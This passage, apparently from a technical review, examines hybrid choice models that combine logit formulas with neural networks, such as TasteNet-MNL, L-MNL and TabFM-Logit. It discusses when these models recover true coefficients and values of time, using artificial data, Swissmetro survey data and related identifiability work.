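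where income is in dollars per minute, and "full" and "flex" are 1 for people with a full-time job or flexible hours and 0 for everyone else.

They compared TasteNet-MNL with three logit models. One left out the three products of characteristics at the end of the formula, one included only the product income × full, and one had the correct specification. The table shows average percentage errors, and elasticity here means the percentage change in an option's probability when its own travel time increases by 1%.

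| Model | Test accuracy | Error in value of time | Error in elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without products | 72.2% | 10.1% | 55% |
| Logit with income × full | 72.4% | 10.1% | 56% |
| Correctly specified logit | 78.5% | 0.5% | 3% |
| TasteNet-MNL | 78.6% | 0.3% | 2% |

Even the formula that generated the data predicts only 78.7% of the test choices correctly, because the rest depends on the random term. TasteNet-MNL therefore did about as well as any model could.

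A 10% error in the value of time leads to much larger errors in elasticity because it accumulates over a trip. The two incomplete logit models were off by an average of $1.70 an hour. If one option takes 30 minutes longer than the other, this error changes the gap between their utilities by 0.85, which is enough for a model to predict a probability of 70% when the true one is 50%. The elasticity depends on that probability as well as on the time coefficient.

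The published coefficients and weights also show which travellers the models were wrong about. These are the values of time, in dollars per hour, for people who earn $30 an hour.

| Traveller | True value | Logit without products | TasteNet-MNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No full-time job, fixed hours | 21.0 | 23.9 | 20.8 |
| No full-time job, flexible hours | 16.5 | 17.3 | 16.3 |
| Full-time job, fixed hours | 33.0 | 30.9 | 33.0 |
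| Full-time job, flexible hours | 22.5 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

In the logit model without products, flexible hours can only lower the value of time by the same amount for everyone, about $6.70 an hour. At this income, the true reduction is $4.50 for people without a full-time job and $10.50 for those with one. The model meets definition two, yet a planner who used it would underestimate how much full-time workers with fixed hours would pay for a faster trip.

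A theory-based model can also give a wrong account of why people differ. Han and colleagues fitted two logit models in which the time coefficient also varied randomly from person to person. In both, the estimated random variation was statistically significant, with a standard deviation of about $3 an hour. The data contained no such variation, since the three characteristics completely determined each person's taste. The effect of the missing products had shown up as unexplained differences between people. Both models fitted the choices somewhat better than the corresponding logit models without random variation, but didn't predict more choices correctly.

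Han and colleagues gave TasteNet-MNL the right overall form, so these results are weaker evidence for data over theory than they may seem. As the model assumed, the artificial travellers traded cost against time linearly, with a cost coefficient of −1 for everyone. The network also received exactly the three characteristics that mattered and had to learn only how they combine.

The incomplete logit models were also easy to beat. Three characteristics have only three pairwise products, and a modeller who included them all would have had the true formula. The experiment shows that a network can supply details a modeller has overlooked, but not that it can work without the modeller's theory.

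*AMXL-z* (2026) includes TasteNet in tests on other artificial data. TasteNet performed relatively well when there was little noise. With more noise, its estimates of one taste clustered too closely around zero to match the true distribution. Observing more choices per person only reduced its average error from 0.212 to 0.211, because TasteNet cannot use a person's repeated choices to update its estimate of their taste.

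### Travellers outside the data

Han and colleagues also tested the claim that theory helps with cases outside the data. They created 200 new travellers with incomes spread evenly from $0 to $60 an hour, although very few people in the training data had incomes near either end. The average error in the value of time rose from 0.3% to 1.6% for TasteNet-MNL, from 0.5% to 1.5% for the correctly specified logit model, and from 10% to 14% for the logit model without products.

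In the July 2022 version of the paper, Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with waiting time as an additional input and trained each network 100 times. They call poor performance outside the training data a major weakness of TasteNet-MNL. A logit model tends to do better there because its formula has the same simple shape everywhere, but they add that this helps only if the specification is correct.

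One of their logit models included the product income × flexible hours but left out the other two products. For people with neither a full-time job nor flexible hours, its coefficients give the following values of time.

| Income | True value of time | Incomplete logit model |
|---|---|---|
| $15 an hour | $13.50 an hour | $14.00 an hour |
| $60 an hour | $36.00 an hour | $50.10 an hour |

Half of the artificial travellers without a full-time job earned less than $15 an hour, and practically none earned $60. The model is accurate for the incomes in its data, but extends a line with the wrong slope beyond them. The slope is wrong because full-time workers in the data earned about twice as much as other people, so the model's estimate of the effect of income includes some of the effects of having a full-time job.

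Adding a correct term to a theory-based formula can make its coefficients less accurate. The average coefficient error was 132% in the model with the added term, compared with 31% in the logit model that left out all three products. Yet the model with the added term predicted choices better, and its error in the value of time was 4.8% instead of 11%. A modeller who added terms one at a time and checked only how well the model predicted would not have noticed that the coefficients were getting worse.

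### TasteNet-MNL on the Swissmetro survey

Han and colleagues then applied the model to 10,692 choices from the Swissmetro survey. They let the network produce all the coefficients, including the constants for the train and the Swissmetro, except the cost coefficient. Loss in the table below is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the chosen option, so lower is better.

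| Model | Test loss | Test accuracy | Value of time: train | Value of time: Swissmetro | Value of time: car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, same time coefficients for everyone | 0.755 | 66.0% | 80 | 84 | 61 |
| Logit, time coefficients vary with age, income and purpose | 0.720 | 67.8% | 103 | 91 | 75 |
| Logit, every coefficient except cost varies with every characteristic | 0.698 | 67.8% | 111 | 90 | 81 |
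| TasteNet-MNL | 0.645 | 70.3% | 140 | 106 | 101 |

The values of time are averages in francs per hour. A loss of 0.698 corresponds to a typical probability of 49.8% for the chosen option, and a loss of 0.645 to 52.5%. The average loss over 100 trainings was 0.652, with a standard deviation of 0.008, so the improvement did not depend on a lucky start. A logit model with randomly varying time coefficients had a loss of 0.703.

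The most elaborate logit model is hard to classify under definition two because it is a standard logit model, but Han and colleagues did not use theory to choose its interactions. They included every pairing of a characteristic with a coefficient, which they note makes the model equivalent to TasteNet-MNL with no hidden layer. The two simpler logit models fit the definition better, but their estimates of the value of time on the train differ, at 80 and 103 francs an hour. The fact that both formulas came from theory doesn't help a planner choose between these figures.

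TasteNet-MNL gives the highest average value of time for every travel mode, mainly because it estimates that more people would pay a lot to save time. Han and colleagues trust its estimates more because it predicts choices better and recovered the true tastes in the artificial data. Neither reason is conclusive, because they knew the model's overall form was right for the artificial data, but it may be wrong for the real data, where nobody knows the true values of time. For example, the model assumes that an extra franc lowers everyone's utility by the same amount.

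The test also probably favoured the network. Each respondent made nine choices, and Han and colleagues split the choices at random between training and testing, so the same people appear in both sets. Because the characteristics have thousands of possible combinations and only about 1,200 people took part, a flexible network could partly learn the habits of particular respondents and score well on their choices in the test set. A fairer test would keep all of a respondent's choices in the same set.

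The choice of model barely affects some forecasts. If the Swissmetro took 1% longer, its share would fall by between 0.41% and 0.45% according to the three logit models and by 0.44% according to TasteNet-MNL. The choice matters much more when a planner puts a price on saved time. Saving train passengers a million hours a year would be worth 80 million francs a year to them under the simplest logit model and 140 million under TasteNet-MNL.

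## Definition three: the true parameters of the interpretable component are recovered

A model meets the third definition only if the estimated coefficients of its interpretable component match the true ones. The first two definitions allowed a cost coefficient of +0.2, but a model with that coefficient fails the third if the true value is −0.2. The third definition therefore directly addresses which of the conflicting Swiss values of time is right, a question a planner cannot settle with the first two.

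Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018) introduced their hybrid model in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Neural Networks*, a conference paper from May of that year, without defining interpretability. They judged the model by whether its coefficients were statistically significant and their ratios plausible. The definition appeared in *Let Me Not Lie* in December 2018, but the 2020 version, published in Transportation Research Part B, replaced it with two conditions. The model must have a "quantifiable uncertainty of its parameters", which in practice means a standard error for each coefficient. It must also have an "understandable or meaningful association with its variables", so that a modeller can derive the effect of an input mathematically.

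The new conditions are easier to meet. A cost coefficient of −0.05 with a small standard error satisfies both, even if the true value is −0.2. The experiments on artificial data still included comparisons of estimates with true values, but recovering the true values was now a way to test a model and no longer the definition of "interpretable".

### The Learning Multinomial Logit

The hybrid model is called the Learning Multinomial Logit, or L-MNL. The utility of option i is

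V_i = f_i(X; β) + r_i(Q; w)

Here f is the hand-written formula, with inputs X and coefficients β, and r is a neural network with inputs Q and weights w. The network has one output for each option, which the model adds to that option's utility.

In a plain logit model, everything the formula misses becomes part of the random term. If some of it follows a pattern in the available data, the network can learn that pattern and take it out of the random term. The remainder should be closer to the independent noise that the logit formula assumes. Sifringer and colleagues therefore expected the network to improve the coefficient estimates as well as the predictions.

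Recovering the true parameters requires adjusting β and w together during training. In one experiment, the true coefficients were −2 and 1. Fitting the formula alone and then training the network with the coefficients fixed gave the same coefficients as a plain logit model, and the network could only improve the predictions. Fitting both components together gave −1.95 and 1.0, although joint fitting does not guarantee recovery in general.

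### Why the formula and the network must not share an input

If cost enters both components, its effect on utility is the sum of two effects, one through the formula and one through the network. The data determine the sum but not how it divides. In the toll example, the true effect is −0.2 per dollar. Costs are never negative, so a single hidden unit can pass them on unchanged, because ReLU(cost) = cost. All of these are then the same function:

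- −0.2 × cost
- −0.05 × cost − 0.15 × ReLU(cost)
- −0.3 × cost + 0.1 × ReLU(cost)

A planner who read the second version would divide the time coefficient of −0.05 by the cost coefficient of −0.05 and get a misleading value of time of $60 an hour. The complete model still behaves as if the value were $15, and its toll forecasts are correct.

Sifringer and colleagues rule this out by requiring ∂r/∂x = 0 for every input x whose coefficient the modeller wants to read, which means that changing x must not change the network's output. The May 2018 paper reported that giving the network the formula's own inputs made "all betas insignificant", but this symptom is not reliable. In the 2020 version, a model with these shared inputs was fitted to the Swissmetro survey and its coefficients stayed significant, so significance tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

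### A test with a hidden interaction

To see whether the L-MNL recovers true coefficients, Sifringer and colleagues generated choices between two options with the utility

V = −1 × p + 0.5 × a + 0.5 × b + 1 × q × c

where p, a, b, q and c are artificial inputs. They imagined a modeller who knows that p, a and b matter but has not discovered that q and c work only in combination. The L-MNL had p, a and b in its formula, and q and c in a network with one hidden layer of 25 units. The plain logit model had a separate coefficient for each of the five inputs and no product. In a further model, all five inputs went into both the formula and the network.

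The researchers generated 1,000 choices for training and 200 for testing, and repeated the whole experiment 100 times. The errors in the table are average percentage differences from the true values.

| Model | Test accuracy | Error in coefficient of p | Error in coefficient of a | Error in their ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the true formula | 77% | 6.4% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Plain logit | 66% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 15.5% |
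| L-MNL | 76% | 7.1% | 15.2% | 11.3% |
| Formula and network share all inputs | 75% | 60% | 74% | 460% |

Even fitting the true formula leaves a 6.4% error in the coefficients, because 1,000 choices are too few to estimate a coefficient exactly. The L-MNL's error is within a percentage point of that, so it recovered the coefficients about as well as the data allowed.

The model with shared inputs predicts almost as well as the L-MNL, but its coefficients are too inaccurate to use. Accurate predictions of new choices are therefore not evidence that a hybrid model has recovered the true parameters. The ratio is the least accurate estimate, probably because the network sometimes captures nearly all of the effect of *a*, leaving a coefficient close to zero in the denominator.

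Sifringer and colleagues also tested in each repetition whether the estimates differed significantly from the true values. The L-MNL's coefficients did not differ significantly in 95% of the repetitions, compared with 97.5% for the true formula, 34% for the plain logit model and 25.5% for the model with shared inputs. The L-MNL's standard errors were thus about the right size here, which supports the first condition in the 2020 version.

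The test conditions were favorable to the L-MNL. The formula was exactly right for p, a and b, and the network received only the two inputs it needed, which were unrelated to those in the formula. Further experiments varied the size of the network and the relation between the inputs.

With no hidden units, the L-MNL is a plain logit model. As the researchers added units, the coefficients moved towards their true values, and they stayed there for networks of between 10 and 100 units. Smaller networks had not fully learned the interaction, and much larger ones, of up to 5,000 units, began to fit noise in the training data. A modeller can also vary the network size on real data and look for a range over which the coefficients hardly change. Estimates from such a range do not depend on an arbitrary choice of size, but they could all be wrong by the same amount.

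For the other experiment, the authors replaced q with a mixture of p and q:

q′ = s × p + √(1 − s²) × q

The number s sets how strongly q′ is correlated with p. At s = 0 the two are unrelated, and at s = 1 the network receives p itself, the shared input that the method forbids. Up to a correlation of 0.4, the L-MNL was practically as accurate as the true formula, and up to 0.8 its errors were smaller than those of the plain logit models. The problem therefore grows gradually with the correlation, and a modeller who only checks that no column of data appears twice may miss it.

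Sifringer and Alahi, who helped develop the model, later met the same problem in a case where checking a list of columns would not reveal it. Their paper *Images in Discrete Choice Modeling* (2023) used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide who should be harmed when a car's brakes fail. The formula received a table describing each scenario, and the network received a picture of it. The network learned to extract the table's contents from the picture, which distorted the formula's coefficients. Changing the network's architecture gave inconclusive results. Blacking out the parts of each picture that repeated the table, or painting over them with background, worked better.

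### Wrong coefficients with the right ratio

The plain logit model misses both coefficients in the table by 26.7%, but its ratio is off by only 15.5%, not much more than with the true formula. The explanation is the shrinkage that omitted inputs cause in logit coefficients, since the plain model leaves out q × c. From the way Sifringer and colleagues generated the inputs, the omitted part has a variance of about 2.44. The rescaling formula that Mood used gives a factor of

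√3.29 / √(3.29 + 2.44) ≈ 0.76

so the coefficients should shrink by about 24%, close to the observed error.

The factor is the same for every coefficient, so it cancels out of the ratio of any two, as it did for the drivers in the second city. A planner who needs only the value of time has no reason to reject such a model, even though it fails definition three.

The plain logit model did even better on the ratio in the significance tests, where its estimate was consistent with the truth in 97% of the repetitions, against 94% for both the true formula and the L-MNL. These tests are more trustworthy than the ratio errors in the table, because the printed formula for those errors uses the absolute error of each coefficient. If one coefficient were 10% too small and the other 10% too large, the formula would give an error of zero, although the ratio would be off by 18%.

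Forecasts of average behaviour can also stay accurate when the true coefficient is not recovered. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, simulated samples of 3,000 yes-or-no choices with two unrelated inputs, and fitted logit models with and without the second input. Leaving it out lowered the average estimate of the first coefficient from 1.00 to 0.66, but the average change in probability per unit of the first input was 0.129 in both models. The smaller coefficient moves the predicted probabilities towards one half, where each unit of utility has a larger effect, and this larger effect almost exactly offsets the smaller coefficient. When Cramer repeated the simulation with five other distributions of the omitted input, the average effect never changed by more than 0.4%.

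Definition three can therefore reject a model that gives the right value of time and the right average response to a toll. Such a model can still predict individual choices poorly, as the plain logit model in the table did. It predicted only 66% of choices correctly, because it could not capture which option the hidden interaction favoured for each person.

The estimated ratio is reliable only if whatever the formula omits is unrelated to what it includes. In another experiment by Sifringer and colleagues, the true coefficients of p and a were −2 and 1, and q had a coefficient of 1 but also helped to determine p. On average, q rose by a third of a unit for each unit rise in p. A logit model without q includes that part of q's effect in p's coefficient, which changes the ratio from −2 to about −1.67. An L-MNL with q in its network recovered the true ratio about as well as the true formula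 did, even though the correlation between p and q was almost 0.6.

The ratios were also wrong in an experiment that combined inputs from real Swissmetro respondents with an invented, highly curved utility, which had terms such as the fifth power of income. The true coefficients were −1 for time and −2 for cost. A logit model with all the relevant inputs but no curved terms gave −0.65 and −1.63, which understates the value of time by 20%. With only time and cost in the formula, the value was 29% too low. The L-MNL gave −1.01 and −1.99. This is the strongest case for the L-MNL, because a planner who used a plain logit here would have had the wrong value of time as well as the wrong coefficients.

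### Real travellers have no known true values

Nobody knows the true coefficients for the real choices in the Swissmetro survey. Sifringer and colleagues used 9,036 choices by people who could take the car, the train or the Swissmetro. They fitted the L-MNL twice, once with the full formula that Bierlaire and colleagues had used and once with a formula containing only cost, time and the interval between departures.

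Their "value of time" is the cost coefficient divided by the time coefficient. This is the inverse of the usual ratio, so it rises where the usual value falls. The table gives the usual value, calculated from their coefficients. Cost is in hundreds of francs and time is in hundreds of minutes. The test log-likelihood measures how well each model predicts new choices, and values closer to zero are better.

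| Model | Cost coefficient | Time coefficient | Value of time (francs per hour) | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | −0.70 | −1.34 | 116 | −1,433 |
| Logit with all available inputs | −1.06 | −1.33 | 75 | −1,322 |
| L-MNL, full formula | −1.38 | −1.56 | 68 | −1,181 |
| L-MNL, short formula | −1.67 | −1.77 | 64 | −1,108 |

Between the first row and the last, the cost coefficient more than doubled, while the time coefficient grew by about a third. A smaller random term would have raised both by the same factor. So either the plain model left out something related to cost, or the network introduced an error.

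Sifringer and colleagues prefer the first explanation because other improvements to the logit model move the ratio in the same direction as the fit improves. A cross-nested logit model, which allows for similarities between options, gives about 102 francs an hour, and a model in which tastes vary randomly gives about 83. This is reasonable evidence, but the model that shares all its inputs between formula and network also fits the trend, at 77 francs, and its authors had shown that such coefficients cannot be trusted.

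TasteNet-MNL, the other hybrid model, raised the value of time for every mode compared with the logit models of Han and colleagues, whereas the L-MNL lowered it. The two teams used somewhat different samples and formulas, and their simplest logit models already gave different values, 116 francs an hour in one case and between 61 and 84 in the other. Each team had shown on artificial data that its model recovers the true parameters, but these results don't show which model did so for the Swiss travellers.

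Smaller coefficients are just as hard to judge. Each piece of luggage makes the car less attractive in the plain logit model (coefficient −0.114) but more attractive in the L-MNL with the full formula (+0.116), and both coefficients are statistically significant at the 5% level. The coefficient for holding an annual rail pass fell from 1.54 to 0.21 and was no longer significant. In May 2018, the authors suggested that the network could infer who held a pass from a trip's origin, destination and purpose. By 2020 they had checked the correlations between the inputs, found no sign of this, and thought that the plain logit model might have exaggerated the effect.

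The idea of a true coefficient is also problematic, because researchers set the scale of the coefficients in an artificial experiment, but for real people the scale is a convention. When Sifringer and colleagues added an influence that was left out of both the formula and the network, the L-MNL's average error for p rose from 7.1% to 11.2%. No survey measures every influence, so the coefficients from a real survey would differ from those of a model that included more influences, even if the formula were perfect. Only the ratios of the coefficients have a true value that does not depend on what the researchers measured.

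### What lies outside the formula

Only three of the 17 inputs in the short version of the L-MNL have a coefficient. The definition applies only to those three, so a modeller could make it easier to meet by moving more inputs into the network. Arkoudi, Azevedo and Pereira (2021), in *Combining Discrete Choice Models and Neural Networks through Embeddings*, objected to leaving some inputs without coefficients. Their model turns each category of an input, such as a trip purpose, into one number per travel option, and then estimates coefficients for all the inputs. For an input inside a network, a modeller can only approximate the effect at particular data points, and Salvadé and Hillel warn that these effects are not guaranteed to be valid elsewhere.

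Even when the cost coefficient is exactly right, the predicted effect of a toll depends on the network. Suppose the coefficient is −0.2 per dollar and the network correctly adds 2.2 to the utility of one of two otherwise identical routes for a group of drivers. A $2 toll on that route lowers its share from 90% to 86%. If the network wrongly added nothing, the model would predict a drop from 50% to 40%, which is ten percentage points instead of four.

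Han and colleagues object to separating the inputs at all. Because the L-MNL only adds the network's output to the utility, they conclude that it makes the constants flexible but leaves everyone with the same sensitivity to cost and time. If income perfectly separates the drivers whose cost coefficient is −0.1 from those whose coefficient is −0.3, an L-MNL with income in the network and cost in the formula would estimate a single coefficient near −0.2. It would forecast that about 40% of each group stays on the tolled route, when the true figures are 45% and 35%. Definition three does not properly apply here, because there is no single true cost coefficient to recover.

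The modeller can partly repair this by hand. The condition ∂r/∂x = 0 applies only to the input whose coefficient is being interpreted, so other inputs may appear in both components. In Optima, a second Swiss survey, Sifringer and colleagues let cost interact with income in the formula and gave income to the network as well. Changing the cost still didn't affect the network's output. But the modeller has to think of the interaction first, whereas the L-MNL was meant to help with interactions that nobody has thought of. TasteNet-MNL can learn such interactions from data.

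Han and colleagues also call the choice of inputs for each component arbitrary, and results from the two surveys partly support this. On the Swissmetro data, shortening the formula improved the L-MNL's predictions. Optima had only 1,089 answers for training, and there the L-MNL with a full formula predicted 79.2% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.7% for a plain logit model, while the one with a short formula overfitted and predicted poorly. A modeller can use such comparisons to choose the division of inputs that predicts best, but the resulting model may still have the wrong coefficients, as the model with shared inputs did.

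## How the learned component can spoil recovered parameters

The Learning Multinomial Logit failed to recover its coefficients when the formula and the network shared inputs. Keeping cost out of the network does not always prevent this, because cost may be predictable from the network's other inputs. A modeller can protect the coefficients by estimating them separately, but the model can still give wrong answers to what-if questions.

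### The ridge of equal fit

Suppose that before the toll, driving costs 50 cents a mile on every route. The modeller puts cost and time into the formula, and gives the network the distance, along with the driver's age and income:

V = β × cost − 0.05 × time + r(distance, age, income)

Cost is not among the network's inputs, but the network can calculate it as 0.5 × distance. Now add a number c to the cost coefficient and subtract c × cost inside the network:

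V = (β + c) × cost − 0.05 × time + [r(distance, age, income) − c × 0.5 × distance]

The two changes cancel for every trip in the data, so every predicted probability stays the same. These models therefore have the same likelihood, and training can stop at any of them.

With a true coefficient of −0.2, the value of time is 3 / (0.2 − c) dollars an hour.

| c | Cost coefficient | Value of time |
|---|---|---|
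| −0.1 | −0.3 | $10 an hour |
| 0 | −0.2 | $15 an hour |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | $30 an hour |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | $60 an hour |
| 0.19 | −0.01 | $300 an hour |

Forcing the cost coefficient to be negative rules out only values of c at or above 0.2. Collecting more trips does not help either if they also cost 50 cents a mile.

When the network received cost itself, the coefficients were misleading but the toll forecasts were still correct. Here the forecasts are wrong too, because a toll makes a route more expensive without making it longer. The network's output stays the same, and only the cost term changes. With a cost coefficient of −0.05, the model predicts that a $2 toll lowers the route's share from 50% to 47.5%, but the true figure is 40%.

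### The same problem in scientific models

Scientists who combine equations with neural networks also run into this ridge. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues describe one in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning* (2024). Plants and soil release more carbon dioxide when it is warmer, and a standard formula for this is

respiration = base rate × Q^((temperature − reference temperature) / 10)

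where Q is the factor by which respiration grows when the temperature rises by ten degrees. A network supplies the base rate. If the network also receives the temperature, it can multiply the base rate by c^((temperature − reference temperature) / 10), while the formula uses Q / c instead of Q. The product is the same for any positive c.

Cohrs and colleagues generated artificial data with a true Q of 1.5 and fitted the formula and the network together. When temperature was an input to the network, the average estimate of Q was between 2.1 and 2.3 at every sample size, and the spread hardly narrowed with more data. Without temperature as an input, the estimates approached 1.5.

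They then repeated the fit from 100 random starting points, using real night-time measurements from a station in Austria. When the network did not receive the temperature, the estimates of Q averaged about 1.3, close to the value of about 1.4 found in earlier research. When it did receive the temperature, the estimates lay between 2.5 and 3.5. Mathematically, any positive value would have fitted in that case, and the estimates clustered only because of the starting value, the network's architecture and the first steps of training. A scientist who saw only those estimates might have reported a Q of about 3 with moderate uncertainty. Repeated training exposed the unreliable networks in the Singapore study because their results differed, but it can miss a ridge of equally good solutions if training tends to stop at the same part of it.

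Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, describes the problem in a way that also covers models in which the network transforms the formula's output instead of adding to it. Fix the scientific parameter at some value θ, train the network as well as possible, and record the loss:

J(θ) = the lowest loss that any network weights can achieve with this θ

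If J is about equally low for every θ, the data don't favor any value over another. The formula's parameter is then not identified, even if it was before the network was added.

One of Takeishi's experiments used measurements from a real wind tunnel. The model predicted the air pressure from the loads on two fans and the position of a hatch, but its formula left out the effect of the hatch. With ordinary training, the estimated parameter differed by 0.70 from a reference value suggested by earlier work. A different training method reduced this gap to 0.02. The prediction error fell only from 53 to 51, so someone comparing the two models by their predictions would hardly have noticed the difference in the parameter.

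A network can also learn the wrong thing while leaving a formula's parameter roughly right. In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024) studied models that infer the hidden properties of a system from observations. For a pendulum, the formula describes ideal motion, and the network has to account for friction and an outside force. They argue that the formula's parameter would be identifiable on its own, but that the network's hidden variables are not, and that a flexible network can dominate the formula during training.

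They compared two existing hybrid models with their own. All three reproduced the observed swings well, with errors of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.03. When the same pendulum started from a different position, the existing models' errors rose to 2.4 and 1.7, while the new model's error was 0.07. A good fit to observed swings therefore did not show that a model had learned how the pendulum works.

The new model uses groups of observations that come from the same system. Ye and colleagues proved that this can identify the network's hidden variables up to a linear transformation if the data cover enough different systems (at least seven in the pendulum example). Their theorem also requires that different hidden variables never produce the same observations, and the method works only if we know which observations belong together. Several answers from one survey respondent could form such a group, but the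 theorem is about the network's hidden variables and does not guarantee that a cost coefficient would be right.

Adding a network does not always make parameters this much harder to recover. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) studies differential equations in which a network replaces an unknown term, and concludes that the loss of identifiability is often surprisingly small, especially when the network's architecture incorporates prior knowledge. Scientists can also sometimes determine whether parameters are recoverable before they collect data. In *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, Loman, Browning and Baker (2026) used algebra to study models whose equations are known but whose link to the measurements is not. They proved general results about when the link and the parameters can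 and cannot be recovered together.

### Choosing a point on the ridge

A common remedy is a regulariser, which penalises large weights or the network's contribution to the prediction so that some points on the ridge have a lower loss than others. Takeishi proposed a third approach, based on the idea that a wrong parameter forces the network to compensate with finely tuned weights. At each training step, the method moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours networks whose predictions stay accurate when their weights change slightly.

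The table gives the average error in the scientific parameter over five runs.

| Experiment | Ordinary training | Penalty on weights | Penalty on the network's contribution | Takeishi's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.0199 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
| Chemical reaction | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Wind tunnel | 0.696 | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.022 |

No remedy was best in every case. The penalty on weights helped a great deal with the pendulum but did not help at all with the wind tunnel. The penalty on the network's contribution gave the best estimate for the pendulum, but it made the prediction error about five times as large, so a modeller who picked the remedy with the best predictions would have rejected it.

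All three remedies assume that the simplest explanation is right, and Takeishi acknowledges that they do not necessarily find the correct value. Suppose drivers enjoy longer routes because they are more scenic, so each mile adds 0.05 to the utility. At 50 cents a mile, that adds 0.1 per dollar, which offsets half of the true cost coefficient of −0.2. The simplest model has a cost coefficient of −0.1 and a network that contributes nothing. A penalty on the network's contribution would select this model, and the estimated value of time would be $30 an hour instead of $15.

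Testing on new data cannot determine how strong the penalty should be. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* points out that the likelihood is as flat along the ridge for validation data as for training data. A very strong penalty on all the parameters produces a single answer, but only by shrinking the coefficients and worsening the fit.

### Two-stage fitting and double machine learning

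The modeller can also fit the formula first, freeze its coefficients, and only then train the network. The first stage has no ridge because no network is present to compensate for a change in the coefficients. But whatever the formula leaves out can still distort them. In the example with scenic routes, the first stage also gives a cost coefficient of −0.1.

Double machine learning, introduced in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016), instead uses flexible models to account for the other inputs, while protecting the parameter of interest from their errors. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, explain it with the model

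Y = θ × D + g(X) + noise

where θ is the number we want and g is an unknown function. For example, Y could be the number of trips a driver makes each month, D the cost of a trip, and X the distance and the driver's income. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict Y from X.
2. Train another model to predict D from X.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values of Y and D.
4. Fit a straight line that relates what is left of Y to what is left of D. Its slope is the estimate of θ.

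Suppose drivers with a certain income and distance pay $6 and make ten trips on average. One of them pays $8 and makes nine trips. That driver pays $2 more than average and makes one fewer trip, which suggests that each extra dollar prevents half a trip. The estimate combines such comparisons across all drivers.

If distance fully determines cost, nothing is left of D after step 3, and the slope in step 4 is undefined. Double machine learning therefore cannot recover a parameter on an exact ridge, but the undefined slope reveals the problem. If some routes already have tolls, so that distance does not fully determine cost, the method uses only the part of the cost that distance does not explain.

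Both prediction models make errors, but in the four-step procedure these errors affect the estimate of θ only through their products and squares. If both predictions are off by 0.1 in suitable units, the effect on the estimate is around 0.01. Statisticians say that the estimate uses an orthogonal score, which means that small errors in the predictions have no first-order effect on the equation that determines θ. With a simpler method that estimates g and subtracts it from Y, any error in g would pass directly into the estimate of θ.

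The other protection is cross-fitting. A flexible model partly memorises its training data, so its prediction for a driver it has seen is too close to what that driver did. The modeller therefore splits the drivers into, say, five groups and makes the predictions for each group with models trained on the other four.

The guarantees hold only if the data would determine θ if the other functions were known, X includes everything that confounds the effect of D, and the prediction errors shrink fast enough. A common benchmark is that the errors fall faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and the product of two such errors is 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling error. Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method achieves this rate for a completely unrestricted function of many inputs. In their re-analysis of pay on an online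 job platform, different reasonable choices of learning method led to different conclusions.

Cohrs and colleagues applied the procedure to respiration by taking logarithms, which turns their formula into a sum. Their estimates of Q came closer to the true value of 1.5 with less data than those from joint fitting. They also stayed accurate when the researchers used dropout, which randomly disconnects parts of a network during training. With joint fitting, dropout made the estimates much too high in small samples. After estimating Q, the researchers could fix its value and let a new network use the temperature, since the network could no longer change Q.

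The four steps do not carry over directly to a logit model, because choice probabilities are not a linear function of cost. A choice modeller would need a different orthogonal score.

### TabFM-Logit

*Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* applies two-stage fitting to a hybrid model called TabFM-Logit. Its learned component uses the predictions of a tabular foundation model, a large network already trained on many tables of data. One such model, TabPFN, takes a table of past choices and a new case, then predicts the new choice without any change to its weights. The researchers also tested another, Mitra.

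For each choice in a survey, the foundation model produces a list q of probabilities, one per option. TabFM-Logit then calculates the utility of option k as

V_k = (logit formula for option k) + g_k(q)

where g is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In the first stage, g is zero and the modeller fits an ordinary logit model whose time and cost coefficients must be negative. In the second stage, those coefficients stay fixed and only g is trained. The team used cross-fitting to obtain q for the training data, so the foundation model never predicted a choice it had already seen.

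The team proved two propositions. According to the first, if q stays fixed when an input changes, the ratio of any two inputs' effects on utility is exactly the ratio of their logit coefficients. This is because g_k(q) is then a constant, so an extra dollar or minute changes utility only through the formula. The value of time is therefore the same as in the logit model, whatever the foundation model predicts.

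The second proposition concerns joint training and describes the ridge from the toll example, with q in place of distance. If each option's cost can be calculated from q, g can approximate any continuous function, and there is no penalty, then for any jointly trained model, other models with different cost coefficients fit equally well, or as close to equally well as desired.

### What joint training did to the coefficients

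The team tried joint training on the Swissmetro survey, on 81,086 real trips in London, and on 6,362 hypothetical choices among wearable devices. Joint training made predictions up to 1.4 percentage points more accurate than two-stage fitting did. But the Swissmetro cost coefficient shrank by a factor of 3.3 with Mitra and 4.3 with TabPFN, and the London coefficient by a factor of 2.8. Across repetitions, the factor ranged from 1.8 to 10. The value of time for Swissmetro fell from 92 francs an hour to between 66 and 74, so the time coefficient must have shrunk more than the cost coefficient.

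The team acknowledges that these results do not confirm the second proposition, which assumes that cost can be calculated exactly from q. In the transport data, a separate model predicting cost from q fell far short of this, explaining only 27% to 54% of the variation in cost. In the wearables data it explained 77% to 96%, but the cost coefficient doubled instead of shrinking.

Another of the team's experiments suggests a different cause. They added a single term, α × log(q_k), to the logit formula and estimated α together with the coefficients. The median cost coefficient fell to between 0% and 17% of its original size. In 16 of 50 repetitions it reached zero, which left the value of time undefined.

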